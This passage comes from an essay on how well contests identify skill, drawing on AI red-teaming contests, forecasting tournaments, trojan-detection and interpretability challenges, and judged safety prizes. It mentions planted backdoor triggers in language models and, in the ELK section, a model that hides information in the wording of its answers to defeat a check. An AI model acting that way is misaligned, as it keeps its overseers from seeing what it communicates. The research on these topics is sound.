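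The bounties were also less repeatable than the break counts. One entrant won eight in the third week and none in the fourth. Another won none in the first two weeks and six in the last. Across all entrants, including the great majority who never won a bounty, the correlation between bounties in the first two weeks and the last two is about 0.44. A long series of first-to-find payments can therefore identify some fast testers, but a company learns very little from a single payment about how the finder compares with other testers, even though it learns a lot about its model.

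### Repeat winners and the October 2026 contest

The best test of whether winners are skilled would be to follow the same people across contests. No published study seems to do this. The weekly leaderboards from 2025 come closest, but they cover a single month and mostly the same models.

There are only hints beyond that. A member of one of the teams with award-winning attacks in LLMail-Inject has the same name as the entrant who came 30th out of almost 2,000 in the Gray Swan challenge a few weeks later. That is an impressive result, but one possible match isn't much evidence. Gray Swan (2025) also reported in June 2025 that it had hired more than ten former entrants as contractors and several as full-time employees. It hasn't said how they compare with people it hired in other ways, and it presumably interviewed them first, so their success wouldn't show that the ranking alone is a good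 way to choose people.

Gray Swan should be able to use its own records to test how well scores in one contest predict scores in the next. It has run several contests since its first in autumn 2024, which had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Correlating the scores of people who entered more than one would take little work, but the result would probably understate the relationship because people who did well are more likely to return.

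The newest contest, run by Gray Swan, began on October 20, 2026, with a $300,000 prize pool that the company called its largest ever. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and that new scenarios for indirect prompt injection would appear every week until November 2. The redesigned platform also has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan can invite top performers to work on paid tests for clients. Gray Swan doesn't seem to have published the results yet.

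Ties at the maximum score should be less of a problem than in 2025, because models have become harder to break. In the 2025 challenge, entrants broke every model on every behaviour. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, they broke the most robust model on only 13 of 37 behaviours, with about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts.

Very hard targets also make the results depend more on luck, because successes become rare. Suppose one entrant can expect two breaks and a rival only one. If breaks arrive at random, the better entrant finishes ahead 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time and finishes behind 18% of the time. If they can expect 20 and 10 breaks respectively, the better entrant finishes ahead about 96% of the time. A contest needs targets hard enough that nobody breaks them all, but easy enough that good entrants break many.

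The skills needed to win may also be changing. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting chatbots to break their rules. An employer reading CVs would probably have overlooked the lawyer, which is a good reason to hold open contests. But Fredrikson also said that attacking today's agents takes much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Even a reliable ranking from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to who is best in 2026.

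## Records of forecasting tournaments

Researchers have tracked the same forecasters from year to year, but nobody seems to have done this with red-teamers. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, an academic team that won a tournament in forecasting world events, run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2013.

### The superforecasters' later years

Each year the Good Judgment Project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. It selected them by a single measure, their rank at the end of a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Some of the experts the project consulted thought this was a mistake. One objection was, "Your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean."

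Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the superforecasters, who worked in five teams of 12, showed no regression towards the mean from one year to the next. Their averaged forecasts in the second year beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions.

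Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), citing Tetlock's book on the project, gives a correlation of 0.65 between individuals' accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters were superforecasters again in the second. If people's skill didn't change between years, the correlation equals the reliability of one year's scores, so about two-thirds of the variation in those scores came from skill.

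These two figures are hard to reconcile if scores depend only on luck and stable skill. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.65, only about 26% of the top 2% would stay there the next year. Keeping 70% would require a correlation of about 0.95. The superforecasters' average score should also have fallen from about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.6. It didn't fall, so something probably improved their forecasts roughly enough to offset their loss of luck.

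Working in elite teams may explain some of the superforecasters' accuracy in the second year. When the project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work together or alone, collaboration improved accuracy by roughly 10%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that superforecasters also shared and discussed their findings so widely that their knowledge overlapped heavily. Each superforecaster's second-year score therefore partly reflected the work of 11 teammates. The project's researchers accept this and call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". They could have separated the effect of elite teams from individual skill by leaving a random half of the top 2% in ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments on the related question of how well the superforecasters would have done without the label.

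Other evidence doesn't depend on the elite group. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time". People who scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge before they entered also forecast more accurately, which lucky outcomes can't explain.

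### Finding a good group without finding the best forecaster

This record is compatible with the argument that one tournament can't identify the best entrant. If the sixty superforecasters were the top 2%, the field had about 3,000 entrants. With a reliability of 0.65 and normally distributed skill and luck, the most skilled of them would come first only about 18% of the time, but would make the top 2% about 90% of the time. The average member of that top 2% would be nearly two standard deviations above average in skill. An employer could therefore use one season to find sixty good forecasters, but usually not to find the best one.

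In Aldous's simulation, even a group of top scorers would leave out the most accurate forecasters, because luck barely affects the relative scores of people who are all nearly perfect. The Good Judgment Project's results can't rule this out, because they show that the people it selected stayed good but not whether it overlooked anyone better.

### AI bots against professional forecasters, 2024 to 2026

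Metaculus has repeatedly compared AI forecasting bots with ten professionals, whom it chooses for their track records and clear reasoning. Bots compete on several hundred questions, and the professionals answer about 100 of the same ones. Metaculus forms a team from the bots that rank highest on the other questions, usually the top ten. It then compares the two teams' combined forecasts on the shared questions, which serve as a held-out round because they weren't used to choose the bots.

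The head-to-head score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of

(bot team's probability for what happened) / (professionals' probability for what happened).

An average of −11.3 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. For comparison, if every event had a true chance of 50%, someone who said 30% or 70% at random would average −8.7 against a perfect forecaster.

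The results come from Metaculus's reports on its January–March 2025, April–June 2025 and spring 2026 seasons, and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bots | Bot questions | Shared questions | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Sept 2024 | 55 | – | – | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 44 | 402 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
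| Jan–March 2025 | 45 | 424 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 96 | 348 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 297 | 99 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | – | – | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is a calculation from Wilson's *p*-value of 0.935. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in autumn 2025.

The first three seasons were enough to show that the professionals were better than the bots, but not whether the gap was growing or shrinking. The pooled gap was about 12 points, with an interval from roughly 6 to 18. Each season's interval was about 20 points wide, so the gap would have had to change by about 15 points between two seasons for the change to be distinguishable from luck. The bots' score fell by 6.4 between the first season and the third, but the true change could have been anything from a fall of 21 to a rise of 9. As Metaculus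 said at the time, the true score might have been the same throughout.

The contest also added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, after using only yes-or-no questions in 2024. The bots did very badly on multiple choice. On yes-or-no questions alone, they scored −9.8 in early 2025, close to their 2024 results. The bot "team" in late 2024 was a single bot.

By spring 2026, the bots' score had risen about 19 points from about nine months earlier, with an interval from 9 to 28, which is much too large a gain to be luck. A different mix of questions explains little of it. If the questions in April–June 2025 had been divided among the three types as they were in spring 2026, the bots would still have scored about −18.7. The bots probably did improve a lot. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that the best underlying models gain about 0.9 points a month, or about 8 points over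 those nine months, and bot makers were also getting better at building on them. However, Metaculus may have asked questions that left less room for disagreement, which would shrink the gap without any gain in skill.

The professionals were still ahead in both 2026 seasons, but by too little to show which team is more skilled. The results don't prove a tie either, because the summer interval is consistent with either team being about 6 points better. At the spring season's level of luck, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 840 shared questions, and detecting a gap of 0.26 points would take about 19,000.

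In spring, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, that would happen by luck only about one time in 200. Winning more questions doesn't show that the professionals were more accurate, because a team with bolder forecasts can win most questions narrowly and lose the others heavily. The bots' wins tended to be larger, so the two teams' average scores were nearly equal.

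### Whether individual bots keep their places

Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters in four seasons from late 2024 to spring 2026, and a different bot came first each time. The group near the top was more stable. The bots pgodzinai and manticAI finished in the top ten in all four seasons, and GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, did so in three.

The program behind a bot's name can change, because makers can switch to newer models and rewrite their instructions. Repeated success is therefore better evidence about the maker than about any one version of the bot. Metaculus's own bots changed much less, so they show how an entrant that stays nearly the same fares as its rivals improve. One that used GPT-4o came 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Another, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came 13th of 55, then 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96. The second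 bot's uneven results are a reason not to read much into ranks. Metaculus points out that newcomers enter in the middle of the leaderboard with zero points, so a bad bot can rank above half the field by missing most of the season.

A comparison within one season avoids most of these problems. Of the ten bots that led on the bot-only questions in spring 2026, six were also among the ten best bots on the 99 shared questions. If the ranking were pure luck, we would expect fewer than one of the ten to repeat. This is good evidence that 200 questions can be enough to identify a strong group of bots, though four of the ten did not repeat.

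Some forecasters who lead one tournament also do well in another. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the August standings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. The bots laertes, cassi and manticAI were first, fourth and fifth, and all three had been near the top of the spring bot tournament. However, the Cup wasn't over, and de Neufville works with a company that enters a competing bot.

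### Why two teams need fewer questions than a full ranking

In April–June 2025, the 20-point gap between the two teams would have been two standard errors from zero with about 18 questions. In spring 2026, nearly 300 questions were too few to separate the top ten bots. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and each average had an interval about 8.5 points wide.

One reason is that neighboring entrants in a large ranking usually have very close scores. The top two bots in spring were 0.65 points apart. Even if their forecasts agreed as closely as the two teams' did, it would take more than 3,000 questions for that gap to equal two standard errors, and nearly 20,000 if the luck in their scores were independent.

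Teams are also easier to measure than individual bots. A median of ten forecasts smooths out many individual mistakes, and two good medians tend to be similar, so most of the luck cancels when their scores are compared. In spring, the difference between the teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, compared with about 32 for a leading bot's score, so 99 questions gave the team comparison a narrower interval than almost 300 gave the individual bots. The interval for the team comparison shrank from about 20 points to 7 between 2024 and 2026, although the number of shared questions hardly changed, because the two teams' forecasts had become much more similar.

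A ranking also involves many more comparisons. To be confident that the winner is better than each of 172 other bots, an organiser needs a lead of about 3.6 standard errors instead of 2, which takes more than three times as many questions. Metaculus therefore treats its rankings of individual bots and professionals with caution. In those rankings, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in summer.

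### Linked questions

Forecasts about AI often succeed or fail together. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is one person's scorecard for ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five categories, such as mathematics and video games, the forecaster chose one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and another with about a 20% chance.

Suppose these probabilities are exactly right. If the ten outcomes were independent, AI would complete all ten tasks about once in 10,000 tries. But suppose the general pace of AI progress determines all ten outcomes, with a 20% chance of a slow year, when AI completes none of the tasks, a 60% chance of an ordinary year, when it completes only the five easier ones, and a 20% chance of a fast year, when it completes all ten. The forecaster's average Brier score is then a good 0.04 in an ordinary year and a poor 0.34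 in a slow or fast one, with no difference in skill. Ten questions linked in this way measure the forecaster's skill about as well as three independent ones.

A contest has the same problem on a larger scale. If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of questions can't reduce the effect of luck more than ten independent questions would. An entrant who expects fast progress on everything could win if progress is fast that year and do badly if it is slow.

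Metaculus reduces the weight of questions it expects to be linked. In late 2024, 280 bot-only questions had a combined weight of about 238. In spring 2026 the weights hardly mattered, since removing them only swapped the bots in 8th and 10th place. But those questions ranged from petrol prices to elections. Weights are less useful in a tournament entirely about AI, because they can correct for ten questions about one product launch but not for a pace of progress that affects every question. The organiser would need questions from several years, or questions on which optimists and pessimists about AI have no reason to disagree.

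Linked questions can still reward a real skill. The maker of pgodzinai, the bot that won in late 2024, thought it did well partly because it forecast related questions together. Other bots often gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

### Questions that resolve years later

Metaculus's bot tournaments use questions that resolve within a few months, but many important questions about AI won't have answers for years. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that this limits what the results can show. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is sound, because forecasters who are skilled at predicting the next three months are not necessarily skilled at predicting the next ten years. In an earlier study described by Mellers and colleagues, Tetlock asked professionals about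 political events up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

Scoring a tournament before all its questions have resolved favours people who give high probabilities, because a question about whether something will happen by the end of the year can resolve early only if it happens. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a true probability of 30%, and the events are spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 15 questions have resolved, all of them yes. On those 15, a forecaster who said 60% on every question has a Brier score of 0.16, while one who correctly said 30% has 0.49 (lower is better). By the end of the year, when all 100 have resolved, the first forecaster's score is 0.30 and the second's is 0.21. One bot maker told Metaculus that choosing a mix of models by their results on early-resolving questions had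 not worked well.

Atanasov and Himmelstein review other ways of finding good forecasters when outcomes are slow to arrive or organisers can't ask 100 questions. An organiser can score people by how close they are to the crowd's forecast, look at how often they update, give them reasoning tests, or check their credentials. This list runs roughly from most to least closely related to skill, and all four rank below a record of accuracy on resolved questions. Scoring by closeness to the crowd, like WOMAC, penalises a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong.

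Waiting is also a problem when the entrants are changing quickly. ForecastBench, a continuing contest with published scores, compares AI models with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up. But *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, notes that the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score hasn't changed since July 2024. The institute was planning a new round with them for autumn 2026. Until then, it was presumably comparing new models with old human forecasts on mostly different questions, which is valid only if the difficulty adjustment is right.

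The same critique points out that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their adjusted score stayed the same, because the benchmark against which the institute scales all scores had moved. The evidence that any AI is ahead of them is weak. For the bot cassi, the institute's test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce at least as large a lead 41% of the time. With 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, luck should make a few of them look better than they are.

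### Entrants who skip questions

The Good Judgment Project's entrants didn't all answer the same questions. *Compromising improves forecasting* says that the project asked roughly 1,600 people to answer at least 25 questions out of hundreds, and many answered more. Comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question removes the advantage of choosing easy questions, but 25 forecasts are still weaker evidence of skill than 100.

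Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a skipped question counts as zero. In spring 2026 a bot called futuresearch had one of the five highest averages but came 41st, because it had answered only 51 questions. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th by total, though its average of 23.2 would have put it fifth among all the bots and professionals. The interval for that average ran from 11 to 35, so fifth place would have been too generous unless Metaculus had first shrunk the average to allow for the missing answers. But ranking by total underrates an able bot that joined late, because it scores the bot as mediocre on every question it missed.

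Some entrants skip questions on purpose. One bot maker stopped submitting forecasts on yes-or-no questions when the bot gave yes a probability above 50%, because it had done badly on such questions before. The maker regretted this, since rivals who answered those questions correctly earned the points.

Entrants also rank higher in the whole field when many others skip questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%, but most entrants had answered too few questions to reach a high total. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, which is below the middle. An employer who sees "top 3%" on a forecaster's CV should therefore ask how many of the other entrants answered most of the questions.

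## Interpretability contests and contests decided by judges

An explanation of how a model works is harder to check than a forecast, because no later event shows whether it was right. Organisers of interpretability contests can avoid this problem by building in the answer beforehand, for instance by planting a trojan in a network or training a network whose circuit (the set of internal parts that performs a task) they already know. This leaves little room for argument about who was right, but contests tend to have few planted answers. Organisers can instead ask judges to choose the best entries. Judges can assess almost any kind of entry, though a different panel might choose different winners.

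### Four secret triggers in one network

The 2024 trojan contest mentioned earlier took place at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and used a single image-recognition network with 16 trojans. Each trojan made the network misclassify images that had a certain trigger; for example, a fork in the picture could make it classify the image as a cicada. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges and five entries.

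In the first challenge, entrants used their methods to produce images or captions that hinted at 12 of the triggers. A hundred people then tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One team beat the best earlier method, which had reached 49%. But the 12 triggers were already public, so entrants could adjust their methods until the images looked right.

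The other four triggers were secret and served as a held-out round. Two entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only one, so a single trigger separated the top two from the next two. A method that finds 75% of such triggers in the long run would find all four about 32% of the time, and even one that finds 47% would do so about 5% of the time.

The contest used only one network, so it can't show whether the methods would rank in the same order on another. Four of the 12 public triggers were styles, such as giving the whole image a wood-grain texture, and these remained hard to find with any method. A contest without them could have ranked the methods differently. Organisers also can't easily judge in advance how hard a trigger will be to find. Four of the five entries found the weakest secret trigger, which worked on only 18% of images, but only three found the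 strongest.

### A working trigger that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge applied the same idea to language models. The organisers planted prompts that made a model produce particular outputs, and entrants had to recover the prompts from the outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives two scores for each method. Recall measures how well the method recovered the planted prompts, and the success rate measures how often the prompts it found produced the right output.

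| Method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Baseline with the best recall | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Other method with the best success rate | 0.077 | 0.358 |

The winning team's prompts nearly always worked, but most were not the ones the organisers had planted. A model evidently has many triggers that nobody put there. An entrant who finds one has found a real flaw, but it doesn't count towards recall. Among the other methods, the one with the best recall had the worst success rate and vice versa, so the choice of score could easily have decided a closer contest.

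The winner's lead over existing methods in recall was 0.036. If a method either recovers a trigger or doesn't, and luck is independent between triggers, a contest would need about 800 triggers for that lead to equal two standard errors. This estimate accounts for luck in the choice of triggers but not for differences between models. The lead over existing methods is also weak evidence of how far the winner finished ahead of the second-place team.

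### When test models differ more than the entrants do

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a contest attached to a research workshop, used several models and tasks. In one task, a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Nobody knows the true circuit for this in most models, so the organisers tested whether a proposed circuit could account for the model's behaviour. They replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from a different input and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed.

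Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams competed to find circuits. The fourth was the only entrant in a second track, on locating individual variables inside a model, so its results could be compared only with existing methods.

The organisers scored circuits on private test sets in two ways. The distance score measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. The performance score rewards circuits that include the parts that help the model get the answer right, so higher is better. One leading team combined several existing methods, and the other filtered out connections whose effects were inconsistent. These are their results on the three combinations of task and model that both attempted:

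| Task and model | Distance: combining | Distance: filtering | Performance: combining | Performance: filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

Combining won all three comparisons on performance, while filtering won two of the three on distance. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Even combining's three wins on performance are weak evidence, because if two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

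Scores varied between test models by much more than most of these margins. On the multiple-choice task, the filtering method's distance score was 0.08 and 0.07 on two models but 0.45 on a third, where an existing method scored 0.09. On the names task, the third team's method scored 0.02 with GPT-2, matching the best score, but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5, where a random circuit scores 0.72. If the contest had used only GPT-2, that method would have looked as good as any other.

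The filtering team submitted circuits for nine of the 11 combinations, while the other two teams submitted circuits for three each. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited computing power or time may explain the gaps, in which case the ranking partly reflects resources.

A good score on a private test set doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. In the second track, the best method used a flexible function to read a variable from the model's activity. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use, because they can learn to compute the variable themselves. A function that did this would score just as well on hidden examples of the same task.

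An organiser who collects entrants' programs, not just their answers, can test those programs again later. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the test team for the TrojAI Challenge, a contest in detecting trojaned models, studied how specialised the submitted detectors were to the leaderboard and how sensitive they were to the kind of AI being tested.

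### Three prizes that judges decided

Judges chose the winners of three of the best-known AI safety prizes. None of the organisers seems to have published how often the judges agreed.

| Prize | Entries | Prizes | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, 2025 | More than 600 | Ten of $50,000 offered | Seven, named |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 of $5,000 awarded | A panel of unstated size |
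| ELK prize, 2022 | 197 | 32 of $5,000 to $20,000 awarded | The organisers |

OpenAI's challenge, held on Kaggle, asked for previously unreported flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It attracted more than 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Each team could submit up to five findings. A participant's copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), lists five criteria, each scored from 0 to 10: severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. The judges, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, also graded the clarity of the report.

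The rules describe levels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each criterion. On novelty, 5 means a substantially new pathway and 10 means a breakthrough. Two judges who agree that a finding is substantially new but disagree about whether it is a breakthrough could therefore differ by 5 points, as much as the gap between a duplicate and a substantially new finding. The schedule also gave judges only 16 days, so if three judges had read each of 600 submissions, every judge would have had to read about 16 a day.

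The Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Reviewers scored each submission from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including how clear the trend was, how harmful the failure could be and how surprising it was (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The organisers made the final decisions, informed by these reviews. They also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win just because its author had fitted it to the quirks of public models. They didn't award the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes, because they decided that no entry met the standard.

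The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the ELK prize for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC asked for training strategies for which it couldn't think of a counterexample. In practice, it gave a prize to any proposal that overcame all the counterexamples it had listed so far. Proposals that failed this test could still get an honourable mention and $1,000.

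Applying this rule took judgement. Several proposals would reward a model for giving answers that helped a second AI. One counterexample was a model that hid information in the wording of its answers. The Alignment Research Center thought this was always possible, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals defeated by this counterexample. Other proposals blocked this trick and failed only if the model could hide information in a more elaborate way. The Center considered that a substantial extra assumption and gave these proposals prizes. A judge who thought the elaborate method was just as likely would have put both kinds of proposal in the same category.

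The organisers of the ELK contest admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight winners among the first 25 people to enter, or about a third, whereas only 16% of all proposals won prizes. The early entrants may have been better, but the change in standards could also have contributed.

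### How often two committees disagree

The NeurIPS conference ran an experiment in 2014 similar to the 2021 one with two committees mentioned earlier. In 2021, neither committee knew that the other existed.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. The disagreement rate in the 2021 experiment was similar, at 23%. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that committees accepting the same share of papers by lottery would have disagreed on 35%.

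The committees disagreed most about the top papers, which matter most for prizes. In 2021 each committee also recommended a few papers for talks or other special attention. One chose 29 and the other 25, but they agreed on only three. Random selection would have produced about one match. If one committee put a paper in this top 3%, the other had only an 11% chance of doing the same. OpenAI's contest was more selective, with ten prizes for 600 entries.

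Many disagreements were over borderline papers. When the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews, 48% of responses were that the paper could have gone either way, and only 7% were that the other committee had been right. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so a panel's unanimity does not guarantee that another panel would decide the same way.

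Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in review scores into three parts: the quality that all reviewers of a paper saw in it, each reviewer's general strictness, and each reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed strictness, half the remaining variation was opinion that the other reviewers didn't share. This corresponds to a reliability of 0.5 for one reviewer, so an average of three reviews should have a reliability of 0.75.

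The two committees' average scores should then have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, which implies a reliability of only about 0.3 for a single reviewer. Reviewers on the same committee therefore seem to have shared some opinions that the other committee didn't. Discussion within committees probably wasn't the main reason, at least in 2021, because the correlation was already 0.58 before discussion began.

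### From conference papers to prizes

Some differences between conferences and prize contests should make judging a prize more reliable. A small panel can read every entry, so a strict judge is equally strict with everyone, whereas at NeurIPS thousands of reviewers each read a few papers. An open contest also attracts many weak entries that any panel would reject. These entries make the scores more reliable overall but don't help judges separate the best 20.

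The NeurIPS experiments may also exaggerate the disagreement slightly, because some authors in 2021 put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy was doing better. In 50 cases, they answered only that copy's reviews.

However, NeurIPS reviewed papers more carefully than most prize contests review entries. It gave nearly every paper at least three reviews, let authors reply and took about four months.

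### More judges, hidden names and clearer criteria

Adding judges reduces the luck that comes from individual opinions. The table assumes 600 entries, ten prizes, a reliability of 0.3 for one judge, independent luck and normally distributed scores. Quality is the average score an entry would get from very many judges, measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Judges per entry | Reliability | Average quality of the winners | Winners that a second panel would also choose |
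|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.7 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.9 of 10 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 3.2 of 10 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 2.3 | 4.6 of 10 |

Going from one judge to three improves the winners' quality more than going from three to 12. Even with 12 judges, a second panel would replace more than half the winners, so an entrant who just missed a prize can conclude very little from the result. The winners are still good on average in every row, so three judges are enough for a sponsor who wants ten strong reports.

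Adding judges can't correct an opinion they all share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on how many references each paper contains. Such committees would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range may explain part of the difference between the two correlations. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the result suggests that judges are more useful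 for removing poor entries than for ranking good ones.

Hiding entrants' names helps prevent judges from favouring a famous laboratory or a friend, although in a small field they may recognise the work anyway. Judges can still disagree about the work itself. The 23% disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS reviews occurred even though authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other.

Published criteria tell entrants what to work on and stop judges from each using their own definition of quality. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and then combining the scores with weights that the committee has agreed. This would remove disagreement over the weights, but judges may still disagree about each criterion. In 2014 reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. The two committees' answers had a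 correlation of only 0.27, much lower than for the overall score. (The question had only two possible answers, which accounts for some of the difference.)

Criteria can also reward presentation. AI Village, which organises red-teaming events, used a rubric with one category for whether a finding was a violation and two for how well the entrant argued the case. Writing skill carries over to other contests, but an employer hiring someone to find flaws may not want to give it that much weight.

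Simple yes-or-no questions are easier to judge reliably. In its red-teaming challenge, GSMA counts an attempt as successful if two of three judges approve it. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Majority voting doesn't help if a misleading answer fools all three judges.

### Repeating the finalists' results

Some disagreements at NeurIPS arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. An organiser can catch many such errors by repeating the finalists' experiments. OpenAI made this easier in its challenge by asking entrants for reproducible evidence and giving the highest reproducibility marks to findings that came with an automatic demonstration.

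In the Inverse Scaling Prize, the organisers tested entries on private models and had people check at least 50 examples from each winning task. The checkers agreed with the answers at least 98% of the time. Neither test measured how much a failure mattered, so the judges had to assess that themselves. Many tasks showed the required trend but didn't win a larger prize because the entrants hadn't demonstrated serious real-world consequences.

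Even a finding that replicates may not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on larger models and found that performance began to improve again on six of them. The winners had correctly described the models available to them, but a funder would have been wrong to expect those six trends to continue. The ELK prize proposals were theoretical and could not be rerun, so the closest equivalent to replication was the organisers' search for counterexamples.

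### Rewarding ideas that no test anticipated

Supporters of judged contests can reply that a fixed test rewards only what its designers thought of measuring. Casper and colleagues concede this about their own competition, where the score gave no credit for some of the methods' strengths. One method that didn't set the record was well suited to showing unusual features, another could quickly test any concept a user typed in, and a third produced the most realistic images.

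The Inverse Scaling Prize supports the reply too. Its organisers couldn't have written a test set of the failures, because they were asking people to discover them. The winning tasks suggested four reasons why larger models might do worse, and researchers continued to build on them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) draws on the prize's findings to look for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

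The ELK results are more mixed. Several proposals contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The center also warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value, because many interesting ideas hadn't met the condition for a prize.

Most judged contests also score a single report or proposal from each entrant. However many judges agree that it is brilliant, an employer has seen the entrant succeed only once.
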